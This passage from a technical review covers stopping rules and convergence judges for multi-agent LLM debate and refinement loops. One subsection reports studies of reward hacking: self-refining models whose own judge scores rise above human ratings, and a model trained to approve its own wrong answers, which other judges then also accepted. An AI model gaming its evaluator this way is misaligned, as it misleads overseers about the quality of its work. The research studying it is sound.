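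Requiring a majority instead of unanimity also greatly reduces the wording problem, because a few oddly worded answers can no longer prevent a finding of agreement, as they can when the judge looks for any difference. If each of 15 explanations independently has an 80% chance of matching some common version, all 15 match only 3.5% of the time, but at least eight match 99.6% of the time.

Rules that compare answers still need a way to decide whether two answers match. A program can compare numbers and letters. For longer answers, Ruan and colleagues suggest comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) within a round, and using exact matching, a language model or both across rounds. A language model that treats a difference in emphasis as a mismatch could therefore bring back false continues when it compares answers.

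This rule typically fails when a wrong majority persists. If the candidates in the prime-number example are 17, 17 and 13 in two successive rounds, the loop ends and returns 17. Ruan and colleagues prove that their protocol never replaces an answer with a worse one, but the proof assumes that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test supports this assumption less well than they suggest. On AIME, Llama 3.1-8B rose from 3% to 54.4% after reading the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 70% by itself. Under the assumption, Llama should have reached at least 70%.

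### When the text stops changing

For a loop that revises a single text, a program can measure how much each revision changes the meaning. The method in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* turns every draft into an embedding and calculates the distance between successive drafts:

dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁).

Here eₜ is the embedding of draft t, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The loop stops when the distance has stayed below 0.06 for two consecutive revisions. Requiring two, known as patience, matters because the distances are erratic. They shrank from round to round on average, but fell at every step in only about 5% of the loops. The embedding model runs on the designer's own computer, so the rule needs no further calls to a language model.

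One question asked whether cypress and ajuga are both genera of plants, to which the reference answer is no.

| Round | Words in the draft | Distance from the previous draft | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The rule stopped this loop after round 4. The draft grew by almost half between rounds 3 and 4, but the distance was close to zero. A judge that looked for differences in phrasing or emphasis would have found many.

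The experiment applied several stopping rules to the same stored drafts for 60 questions that each required combining facts from different passages. The baseline always ran six rounds.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Always stop after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
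| Return the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |

The embedding rule saved more than a third of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. Stopping on the critic's approval saved none, because the critic never approved a draft before the cap. It kept criticising, as its role required, much like the medical reviewers played by Qwen3.5-27B, which rejected every initial report. The experiment used a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and a stronger critic might have approved a draft sooner.

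Returning the first draft took the least computation and gave the best results of any rule that a real loop could use. Picking the best draft for each question, which requires knowing the scores, beat the sixth draft by 0.115 points. Choosing the right round could therefore improve the answers, but the distance between drafts didn't show which round to choose. The answers were short and the quality scores noisy, so revision might help longer pieces of writing more.

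An embedding rule typically fails by missing a small change that matters. In the test by Hoche and colleagues, a text-similarity program gave contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91, or a distance of 0.09, which is only just above the threshold of 0.06. The comparison is rough because the threshold was used with a different program and different answers, but a single changed fact in a long draft would probably shift the embedding even less. The rule also doesn't distinguish a finished draft from one that the writer has stopped improving.

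*AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines text similarity with a reviewer's score to decide when to stop revising proposals for telescope time. One model, Qwen-2.5-72B, is both writer and reviewer. Revision stops when two successive drafts have a cosine similarity above 0.90 and the score has changed by less than one point, or after three rounds. Requiring both conditions prevents the loop from ending because the score happens to repeat while the text is still changing a lot.

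Wang and colleagues also want to guard against a writer that responds to criticism with superficial edits, but the rule lets such a writer end the loop sooner. The loop stops when the text stays similar and the score doesn't change, and superficial edits meet both conditions.

Wang and colleagues didn't test the stopping rule separately, but they followed proposals through two revisions. The first raised the acceptance rate from about 33% to 99%, and the second added 0.75 percentage points. A loop that stopped after the first revision would have lost almost none of the gain in acceptance. But that revision raised the average score by only 0.99 points, so a one-point threshold would have counted much of the most useful revision as stagnation. Acceptance is also a weak sign of quality, because in a separate test the full review system rejected only 46.7% of proposals that the team had deliberately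 spoiled.

### Stable votes across a set of questions

Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model debate evaluation tasks, such as deciding which of two answers is better. They ended a debate when all seven copies agreed, and also developed a statistical test for when further rounds no longer change the results.

After each round, the program counts how many of the seven agents are right on each question in the dataset. It then fits a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions to these counts. A beta-binomial distribution describes the number of successes in a group whose success rate itself varies, and a mixture of two can represent questions that nearly all the agents get right alongside questions that nearly all get wrong. Finally, the program compares the fitted success rates with those of the previous round, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

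Dₜ = max |Fₜ(x) − Fₜ₋₁(x)|.

Fₜ(x) is the estimated share of success rates at or below x after round t, and D is the largest gap between the two curves. Debate stops when D has stayed below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. Waiting for the second round is useful here as well, because with Gemini 2.0 Flash on one dataset, D dropped below 0.05 by round 3, rose again, and settled only from round 6 on.

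The test stopped debates after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and dataset. Accuracy was at most 1.03 percentage points lower than after the full ten rounds, and the drop was usually less than half a point.

Despite these results, the test can't replace a convergence judge, because it needs an answer key to count right answers and makes one decision for a whole dataset, not for each question. A designer could use it on a labelled sample to choose a fixed number of rounds for similar questions. The test also can't detect changes that cancel out. If ten questions go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, the distribution stays the same and the debate appears stable.

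Stability also doesn't imply that the debate has helped. With Llama-3.1-8B on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, a simple majority vote got 81.8% right. The test stopped the debate after seven rounds, when accuracy was 73.7%. Accuracy after ten rounds was 74.0%, so the test had correctly detected that it was levelling off, but the debate was still about eight points less accurate than the vote.

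### Letting the unchanged answer compete

A model asked to find faults will usually find some, and a model asked to revise a text rarely leaves it unchanged. *Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) therefore makes "no change" an option in every round.

1. A critic lists problems in the current version, without suggesting fixes.
2. An author writes a revision that addresses those problems.
3. A third agent merges the current version and the revision, without knowing which is which.
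4. Three judges rank the current version, the revision and the merged version, again without knowing which is which. Each judge gives three points to the best, two to the second and one to the last. The version with the most points becomes the current one, and the existing version wins ties.
5. The loop ends when the existing version wins two rounds in a row.

Each role uses a new copy of the model with no memory of earlier rounds. The critic can raise any number of objections, because they change the text only if the judges prefer the revised version. The judges are not asked whether another round is needed.

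If the existing version wins each round independently with probability p, the loop takes an average of (1 + p)/p² rounds to reach the two consecutive wins that end it, or about 2.8 rounds for p = 0.8. If judges ranked the three versions at random, the existing version would win about 40% of the time, including ties, and the loop would take almost nine rounds. In 15 runs with Claude Sonnet 4, the average was 7.3 rounds. Random rankings would end the loop nearly as soon, so its ending is weak evidence by itself that the text has stopped improving.

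The results with Sonnet 4 were still good. On five open-ended writing tasks, such as drafting a remote-work policy, the loop ended after 10 to 28 rounds. A panel of seven model judges gave its final versions an average of 27.8 points out of 35, compared with 22.4 for the best of four simpler ways of revising. In one case the experiment ran for eleven rounds after the loop should have ended, and the panel preferred the version from the stopping point to one from ten rounds later by six votes to one. But each round takes about six model calls, so a typical task needs 60 to 150, while the simpler methods used about 15.

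The benefit was largest for a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with Sonnet 4 as the judge. Its first drafts averaged 33.7 points out of 42. Repeated criticism and revision without a judge lowered the average to 16.3, partly because the model kept deleting content. The competition, in which the judge could reject a revision, raised it to 42. All these scores come from language models, and no human readers checked them.

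Asking the judges to reason before ranking made the loop stop sooner, after 5 rounds instead of 14 or 15 on one task and after 8 instead of 12 on another. This goes against the worry that a judge will find more reasons to continue if it writes out its reasoning. But these judges were told to consider what each version got right and wrong, and whether its detail was "appropriate or bloated", while the TUMIX judge is asked only for differences.

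SHL0MS and Hermes Agent chose to stop after two wins, having compared several settings on 17 runs. Stopping after one win ended the loop almost at once, and in 94% of the runs a later version would have displaced the winner. When three wins were required, 24% of the runs did not end, and with four, 47% did not. They also report that two wins ended all 17 runs after an average of 3.9 rounds, which conflicts with their other figures. That average implies about 66 rounds in total, but the five main runs alone took 80, and another of the 17 is reported elsewhere as having hit its 30-round limit.

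The method failed with a stronger model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on the design of a notification system, the existing version won only 6 of 50 rounds, and the loop never stopped on its own. At that rate, the two wins in a row needed to stop would take 78 rounds on average. The merged version won most rounds, and each time the judges preferred it to the version before. But the text after 50 rounds finished last in the final comparison, with 7 points out of 35, behind the text produced by simply asking for improvements 15 times.

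Requiring a new version to win by at least two points ended the loop after 15 rounds, but the result ranked below most of the simpler methods. On a tighter task, with a 500-word limit and a fixed set of facts, the same model stopped after 10 rounds and came first. Tightening the task didn't reliably end the loop, though, since none of five repeated runs on another short task, a policy memo, ended within 25 rounds. This kind of loop will continue if the model can always produce an attractive alternative, just as the TUMIX loop continues if the model can always find a difference.

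### Fifteen explanations of one answer

Suppose 15 agents all give 13 as the next prime but word their explanations differently each round. A judge that follows the TUMIX prompt literally would continue refinement until the round limit. The other stopping rules would handle this case as follows.

| Rule | Earliest stop | What could keep the loop running |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential test (Morandi) | Round 1 | Low scores for wording that the calibration didn't allow for |
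| Agreement for two rounds (Ruan and colleagues) | Round 2 | Comparing the explanations as well as the numbers |
| Embedding distance with patience (*Semantic Early-Stopping*) | Round 3 | An agent whose new explanation takes a different approach |
| Similarity and score (Wang and colleagues) | Round 2 | A large rewrite, or a score that moves by a point or more |
| Competition with the unchanged answer (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent) | Two rounds after the first draft | Judges who prefer a newly worded explanation |

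The test by Hu and colleagues is missing because it can't be applied to one question on its own, although their simpler unanimity rule would end this debate as soon as all 15 agents gave the same number. The embedding, similarity and competition rules each follow one text, so a designer would have to apply them to all 15 explanations or choose one to follow. For a question with a short answer, comparing the numbers from two rounds takes less computation than any of these rules and ignores the wording. The tyre-pressure question has no number to compare, and a change in the answer's emphasis can alter what the driver does.

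## Does waiting for agreement make the final answer more reliable?

Using a strict judge adds extra rounds, which are worthwhile only if they make the returned answer more likely to be right. Early rounds often do, but later rounds mostly remove disagreement, and the dissenting answer is sometimes right.

### What a premature stop gives up

An agent can discover its own mistake by reading other agents' answers, as agent 1 did in the prime-number example. *When Order Matters* (2026) followed three-agent debates on 50 GPQA questions and found that the accuracy of the majority answer and the rate of unanimity both rose until about round 4, then levelled off. In *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, Medina (2026) had five agents debate 546 questions from a larger version of the same test. On the questions where the agents reached a lasting consensus, accuracy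 rose from 73.2% after round 1 to 81.1% at the end.

Whether a round helps depends on how often agents drop wrong answers and how often they drop right ones. Let A be the share of agents that are right, r the probability that a wrong agent corrects itself in the next round, and v the probability that a right agent abandons its answer. The expected change in A is then

(1 − A)r − Av.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had copies of Qwen2.5-7B debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Wrong agents switched to the right answer 18.9% of the time, and right agents switched to a wrong answer 12.9% of the time. At those rates, a group that is 30% right gains about 9 points in the next round, but one that is 60% right gains nothing because it has more right answers to lose. The rates probably also get worse in later rounds, since the questions still in dispute are the harder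 ones.

Theorists disagree about whether debate should make answers more reliable. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* contrasts two models. In the one by Hu and colleagues, the other agents' answers are evidence about the problem, so reading them can improve an agent's own answer. In the one from *Debate or Vote* (2025), an agent's belief in the right answer moves up or down with what its neighbours say, but its expected value stays the same from round to round (a martingale). Under that model, most of the benefit of having several agents comes from voting.

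Suppose a loop waits for unanimity, the candidates are 13, 13 and 17, and agents copy one another at random until all three match. They end on 13 with probability 2/3, whereas an immediate majority vote always returns 13. Now suppose there are fifteen independent agents and only one possible wrong answer. If each agent is right 60% of the time, an immediate vote is right 79% of the time, but waiting for random copying to produce agreement gives the right answer only 60% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, waiting is better, at 40% against 21% for the vote. Real agents follow the majority more closely than random copying would, so their final answer tends to match the early vote.

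### Right answers disappear before the loop ends

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, Chen and colleagues found that coverage fell in every round, even as the agents' average accuracy rose. The last column of the table is the agents' average accuracy divided by coverage.

| Round | Coverage | Share of agents that are right on the covered questions |
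|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.92% | 41% |
| 2 | 44.20% | 65% |
| 3 | 43.48% | 70% |
| 4 | 37.04% | 86% |
| 5 | 34.85% | 92% |
| 6 | 33.87% | 96% |

At least 450 of the 2,500 questions had a correct candidate in round 1 and none in round 6. Some of those correct candidates may have been lucky guesses. By the end, almost every question had either no correct candidates or close to fifteen.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the questions by how many agents answered correctly. After round 2, the groups with both right and wrong answers shrank toward zero, while the all-right and all-wrong groups grew. They report the reverse from round 1 to round 2, with fewer questions all wrong, and take this as a sign that sharing answers broadens the search at first. Their coverage figures fit the later change but not the initial broadening, because they imply that the share of questions every agent got wrong rose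 from 48.1% in round 1 to 55.8% in round 2.

A judge that waits for uniform answers may keep the loop running until this loss occurs. Suppose four agents answer 13 and eleven answer 17. The judge rightly calls for another round, because the answers differ in substance. It can stop only once all fifteen agree, and because agents usually move toward the majority, they will probably agree on 17. The judge will then stop, as its prompt instructs. The TUMIX judge probably avoided much of the loss by ending most loops after round 2, but a judge that followed the prompt literally would not have.

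Losing a minority answer doesn't necessarily change the result. In the earlier round, 17 would also have won, by eleven votes to four. The loss matters when something other than a vote could have identified the right answer, such as a program that tests the candidates or a human reviewer who checks disputed cases.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different providers judge whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then over three rounds of debate. On the 291 programs for which every response was readable throughout, one round of debate raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, the vote was split on about two thirds of the programs the panel got wrong. By the last round, every wrong decision was unanimous, so a reviewer who checked only split votes would have found none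 of them.

Shu also replaced one model's vote with the result of running some of the program's tests. Before the debate, this corrected 8 of 2,037 decisions and made no correct decision wrong. After one round of debate, it changed no decisions, because the majorities were too large for one vote to overturn. The lost benefit was small, since the 8 corrections concerned only two programs. But programs were excluded when the models' responses were unreadable, which happened most often on disputed programs, so the 291 that remained were easier than the full set of 600. An outside check might have corrected more decisions on the excluded programs.

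### How often is a unanimous answer wrong?

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate ten-option questions from eight fields. The models answered independently in round 1, then debated for up to three more rounds. Among questions that became unanimous, stopping at the first unanimous answer took an average of 1.36 to 1.81 rounds, depending on the field. Accuracy on questions that became unanimous before round 4 ranged from 67.9% in law to 94.9% in mathematics.

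Agreement from the start was much more reliable than agreement reached through debate. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 of the 4,158 questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended with all three models giving the same wrong answer. Of the 2,195 questions on which they agreed from the start, 117 (5.3%) ended that way. Disputed questions are harder, so the debate didn't necessarily cause the difference. Even so, a judge who receives only the last round can't tell a fairly safe consensus from a risky one. More rounds probably wouldn't have helped much, since the accuracy of the majority vote levelled off after the first revision.

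Models can make the same mistake without reading one another's answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to make the same errors, as do more accurate models. Better agents would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might therefore be harder to catch by comparing answers.

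*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) works out when independent answers can agree and still be wrong. If the most common wrong answer accounts for at most 1/L of all wrong answers, it also makes up at most 1/L of all answers, so any answer with a larger share must be right. Agreement above 50% is therefore enough when L = 2, but when L = 1 every error can fall on the same answer, so even unanimous answers can be wrong. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, so a single wrong answer typically accounted for about two thirds to three quarters of the errors.

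Independent agreement can still be strong evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families, answering separately, were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 GPQA questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. The genuine errors among those six came from shared conventions. In one, all four models gave a reaction's energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. This is a reason to use different models and compare their answers before the models debate.

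### A stopping rule that can refuse to answer

*From Debate to Decision* proposes an alternative, Conformal Social Choice, which separates the end of the debate from the decision to trust its answer.

1. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the program averages them.
2. On a set of questions with known answers, the program records how much averaged probability each right answer received. It then finds a cut-off that about 95% of the right answers reach.
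3. For a new question, it keeps every option whose averaged probability reaches the cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the program returns it. If several remain, a human chooses among them, and if none do, a human reviews the whole question.

At a round fixed in advance, the remaining options are guaranteed to include the right answer at least 95% of the time. This holds however badly the agents judge their own confidence, as long as the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. The 95% is an average over all questions, so when only one option remains, it may be right less often. The guarantee also doesn't cover a loop that stops at the first round with one option left, because that loop chooses its round by looking at the answers and may stop when a wrong option is the only one left.

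The cut-offs show how confident the agents became in wrong answers. In engineering, the program had to keep every option with an averaged probability of at least 2.5% in the first round and 0.5% in the last. By the last round, right answers sometimes had so little support that a 1% cut-off would have discarded too many of them.

In the last round, the conformal method left more than one option in 81.9% of cases where the consensus was wrong and 31.9% of cases where it was right. A human would therefore have to review about 1,575 unanimous answers to catch 480 wrong ones. A simpler rule, which sends an answer to a human if its averaged probability is below 95%, caught nearly as many wrong answers (79.4%) and sent fewer right ones for review (26.8%). The conformal method's advantages over this rule are its guarantee and its short list of options.

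When the program stopped as soon as only one option remained, the answers it gave before the last round were right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues rightly call this a selection effect. In law, accuracy was 90.0% instead of 67.9%, but the program answered only 6.2% of the questions and left the rest to a human.

### What the path to agreement reveals

The program's log records whether the answers matched from the start or only after several rounds, which the final answers alone don't show. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses such logs from a medical question-answering system. The system samples eight answers from one model, searches for documents if they differ, and tries again until all eight match or eight rounds have passed.

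On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 13.4% of the answers that were unanimous in round 1 were wrong, compared with 58.2% of the answers from debates that ended in round 4. The level of agreement in the last round barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher on final agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.512, where 0.5 is chance. This is expected, because the system stops at unanimity, so nearly all its final answers have the same level of agreement.

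A score that combined features of the path, such as how often the leading answer changed and how long a minority disagreed, reached 0.696. But agreement in round 1 reached 0.677 by itself, so the rest of the path added little. The path features also correlated almost perfectly with signs of difficulty, such as the number of documents retrieved. A long path is therefore mainly a sign of a hard question, and the rise from 13.4% to 58.2% doesn't show that the extra rounds caused the errors.

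Answers that are unanimous from the start have no path to agreement to examine, so the researchers tested them by searching for evidence against the agreed answer and asking the model again. Across three sets of questions, the model changed 14.0–26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without any new evidence, changed none of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers.

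An answer that changes is more likely to have been wrong than one that stays the same, but the new answer should not be accepted automatically. In a version with neutral instructions, 12.0% of the 100 wrong MedQA answers changed (about 12), as did 3.6% of the 646 right ones (about 23). Accepting every new answer would therefore have introduced more errors than it fixed.

Medina's system, DASE, decides when to stop by tracking agreement across rounds. A marker starts at 0 and can move one step per round, toward +4 if the answers agree and toward −4 if they don't. At +4 the system returns the agreed answer, and at −4 it returns the most frequent answer from all rounds and flags it for review. On the 546 science questions, 81.1% of the answers that reached +4 were right, compared with 41.5% of those that reached −4. Agreement is informative here because many questions never reach it. If a loop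 continues until nearly every question has a unanimous answer, agreement no longer helps separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

### Agreement between agents that are no longer independent

Shared mistakes make agreement weak evidence even in round 1. Extra rounds can weaken it further by making the answers depend on one another. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time, and there is only one plausible wrong answer. If they work independently and all answer 13, the probability that 13 is right is 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If two of them copied the third, the probability is still 70%, but a judge receives the same three matching answers.

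A standard formula expresses this as an effective number of voters. If every pair among n agents has correlation ρ in whether they are right, the group is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Fifteen agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.9 voters, and with a correlation of 0.9 as 1.1. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses this idea to explain why accuracy often rises and then falls in long debates. Early criticism corrects many mistakes while the agents are still fairly independent, whereas later rounds correct fewer and make the votes more alike.

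Batra and colleagues found this loss of independence in their twelve-round debates. Three debating agents became worth about one independent voter, while agents that reconsidered the question alone for as many rounds kept much more of their independence. The researchers also made agents answer immediately after reading the others' responses. When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their minds, this forced answer matched their eventual new answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for agents working alone. Much of the reasoning in a revised response may therefore justify a choice the agent had already made. Debate still improved on the first vote by about one percentage point for two of the three models.

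Models can converge without reading each other's answers. When Shu asked the seven models to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, the rise in unanimity was 79.6% as large as in the full debate. When the models saw the verdicts but not the reasons, it was 91.5% as large. Most of the increase in agreement in that experiment therefore required no persuasion, and a judge would be wrong to treat it as the result of exchanging arguments.

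Medina's comparison shows the rise and fall in accuracy most clearly. When five agents read one another's responses, accuracy on the science questions peaked at 69.4% after six rounds and was 67.8% after twelve, a drop of about nine questions. When the agents answered independently and voted, accuracy was still rising after 70 answers. Medina noticed this pattern only after the experiment and presents it as a hypothesis to test.

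Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether agents need to read one another's responses. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine responses, while in the other condition it reconsidered only its own. The agents in both conditions then voted. GSM-Hard contains grade-school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult multiple-choice questions. Agreement is the share of agents that gave the most common answer.

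| Test | Model | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
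| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

Debate was less accurate in every row, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. With Qwen and Llama, it also produced more agreement. A judge that looked for consensus would have chosen the less accurate group in those four cases.

These results may not carry over to stronger models. The agents were small and identical, and each could read at most 140 tokens of another's reasoning. TUMIX offers a rough comparison for larger models. In one of its variants, fifteen samples of a single agent type share their answers. In SETS, a rival method, a similar agent revises its own answers in separate attempts before a vote. With similar compute, the sharing variant scored on average 0.7 points higher than SETS with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 points higher with Gemini 2.5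 Flash. Using fifteen different agents added another 2.3 and 5.7 points, respectively. Sharing helped those models, but variety among the agents helped more, and continued refinement reduces variety.

### When the judge's scores rise and human ratings don't

An older experiment found a related problem in loops that revise a single text. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 and gave feedback, and the author revised each essay five times. Human readers scored the same versions without knowing which revision they were reading.

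With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human ratings levelled off and then dropped for the last version. Readers saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Another copy of the judge, which received each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones appeared when the author and judge were given the same history, and was no longer statistically significant when their histories differed. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

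Later work found that approval can also rise without accuracy under the stronger pressure of training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to mathematics problems, with its written reasoning suppressed to keep accuracy low. The model's approval rate for its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. After the training, larger judges and judges from other model families were also more likely to accept the wrong answers.

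The danger is smaller for a convergence judge like the one in TUMIX, because its agents never receive its scores or comments and so can't adapt to them. But Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that selecting outputs by a flawed score can favour the score's mistakes even without any learning. A loop that runs until the judge outputs YES selects in this way, because each extra round gives the agents another chance to produce answers that look settled, whether or not they are right.

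Zhou's remedy was to make the judge independent of the candidate answer. The judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the solution but saw the candidate first.

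## How can the judge's strictness be measured and adjusted?

Nobody appears to have published false-continue and false-stop rates for a convergence judge. A designer can measure both by having people label some stored answers, and can then check whether a change to the judge lowers them.

### An audit of the judge

1. Choose a few hundred questions from each kind of task that the loop will handle.
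2. Run the loop to its hard cap on every question, whatever the judge's verdict, and store the candidates from every round.
3. Have two people decide independently, for each round in which the judge could run, whether the answers agree in substance. They should not see the judge's verdicts or the answer key.
4. Run the judge on the same rounds with the prompt and round number that it would receive in the live loop.
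5. For each task, calculate the share of agreeing rounds on which the judge says continue (the false-continue rate) and the share of differing rounds on which it says stop (the false-stop rate).

Running every loop to the cap keeps the stored rounds independent of the judge's decisions. Otherwise, later rounds would be stored only for loops the judge had continued, and nobody could tell whether a loop it stopped early would have gone on to reach a right answer.

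The labellers need a definition of a substantive difference, such as one that changes the conclusion, its conditions or its confidence. They will still sometimes disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooling ratings from people who disagree will often make model judges appear to match or surpass humans, so the audit should report disputed rounds separately.

Other models are a poor substitute for the labellers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs that marked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam against the official answers. The designs were 96.5% accurate on average, but for 553 of the 600 answers, the label used to measure accuracy was the verdict that at least 90% of the designs had agreed on. Any mistake shared by nearly all the judges would therefore have counted as correct.

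Designers should measure a judge's error rates separately for each task because the rates can differ widely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue was wrong on 2.3% of items for MovieLens and 21.8% for Amazon. Error rates can also depend on the agent whose work the judge evaluates (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026), so a designer who replaces the agents in a loop should repeat at least part of the measurement.

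Accuracy alone doesn't show how strict a judge is. If the answers agree in 95 of 100 rounds, a judge that always outputs "stop" is right 95% of the time, but it also stops in all five rounds where they disagree, so its false-stop rate is 100%. Among Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges, switching models rarely changed accuracy much, but it changed the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances by up to 56.1 percentage points.

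### A worked example

Suppose the audit covers 200 questions and the first check, after round 2.

| | Judge says stop | Judge says continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers agree in substance | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Answers differ in substance | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The false-continue rate is 30/120, or 25%, and the false-stop rate is 8/80, or 10%. For a rate p measured on n rounds, the 95% margin of error is roughly

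1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives 25% ± 8 points and 10% ± 7 points. If only 20 of the rounds had differed, the margin on the false-stop rate would have been 13 points, too wide to be very useful. Late rounds are likely to have this problem because few disagreements remain by then, so a designer may need to add harder questions.

The formula assumes that every round comes from a different question. Rounds from the same debate resemble one another, so three of them carry less information than three rounds from separate debates. An audit that includes later rounds should therefore estimate its margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole questions, with all their rounds.

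The two rates can also correct the judge's verdicts on questions that nobody has labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains for judges in general. Let c be the false-continue rate, f the false-stop rate and s the share of new loops that the judge stops at this check. The share in which the answers really agree is then about

(s − f)/(1 − c − f).

If the judge stops 36% of new loops, the estimate is (0.36 − 0.10)/0.65, or 40%. Its margin of error has to include the uncertainty in c and f as well as in s. The correction becomes unreliable with very few labels. In the recommender experiment, one catalogue had only three examples of items missing from it, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

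### Replaying the same answers

The stored rounds also allow a fair comparison between stopping rules. In the protocol of *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, the program runs each question once to the cap and saves every draft. It then applies each stopping rule to the saved drafts in order to find where that rule would stop. Because all the rules receive identical drafts, a difference between them can't come from the randomness of the writing model. The program also avoids generating new drafts for each rule, and it scores each distinct draft only once and reuses the score.

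The protocol counts two sets of tokens separately. A rule's total includes the tokens used for writing, criticism and any judge the rule consults before deciding. It excludes the tokens used to measure the quality of the returned draft, because a live system wouldn't use them. The rule that consulted a quality judge every round used more tokens than always running six rounds. If the judge's tokens had been counted as evaluation, the rule would have appeared to save more than half of the tokens.

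The compute used by the refinement loop includes every call a convergence judge makes to decide whether to stop. Marking the final answers is part of the evaluation.

Replay works only if the stopping rule doesn't influence the answers. TUMIX meets this condition because its agents never receive the judge's comments. Replay wouldn't work for *Reasoning Jury* because its moderator chooses the next speaker, so a different moderator would have produced a different discussion.

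The protocol also guards against reading too much into a small difference. Its thresholds came from 20 questions, and the final comparison used 60 others. The embedding rule showed no detectable loss of quality on those 60, but the scores were too noisy to show that the true loss was below 0.02, the largest acceptable loss. Such a result can simply mean that the test had too few questions.

Now suppose the designer replays the 200 labelled rounds from the worked example with a more lenient prompt.

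| | Old prompt | New prompt | Errors removed | Errors added | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False continues (120 agreeing rounds) | 30 | 12 | 20 | 2 | −15 ± 7 points |
| False stops (80 differing rounds) | 8 | 16 | 1 | 9 | +10 ± 7 points |

These margins depend on how many verdicts changed. With b errors removed and c added among n rounds, the margin is 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Testing the prompts on two separate sets of 120 agreeing rounds would have given the first row a margin of about 9 points instead of 7.

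The new prompt avoids 18 unnecessary rounds but stops 8 more loops too soon. The old prompt therefore ran 2.25 unnecessary rounds for each false stop it prevented, which cost about $6 at $2.54 a round.

### Asking only about meaning

Asking a judge a narrower question can make it less strict. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026), eleven models answered questions about pictures and then judged one another's answers against a reference answer. The judges were instructed to grade on meaning and ignore phrasing and length, but to fail an answer with a different object, colour, count or spatial relation than the reference.

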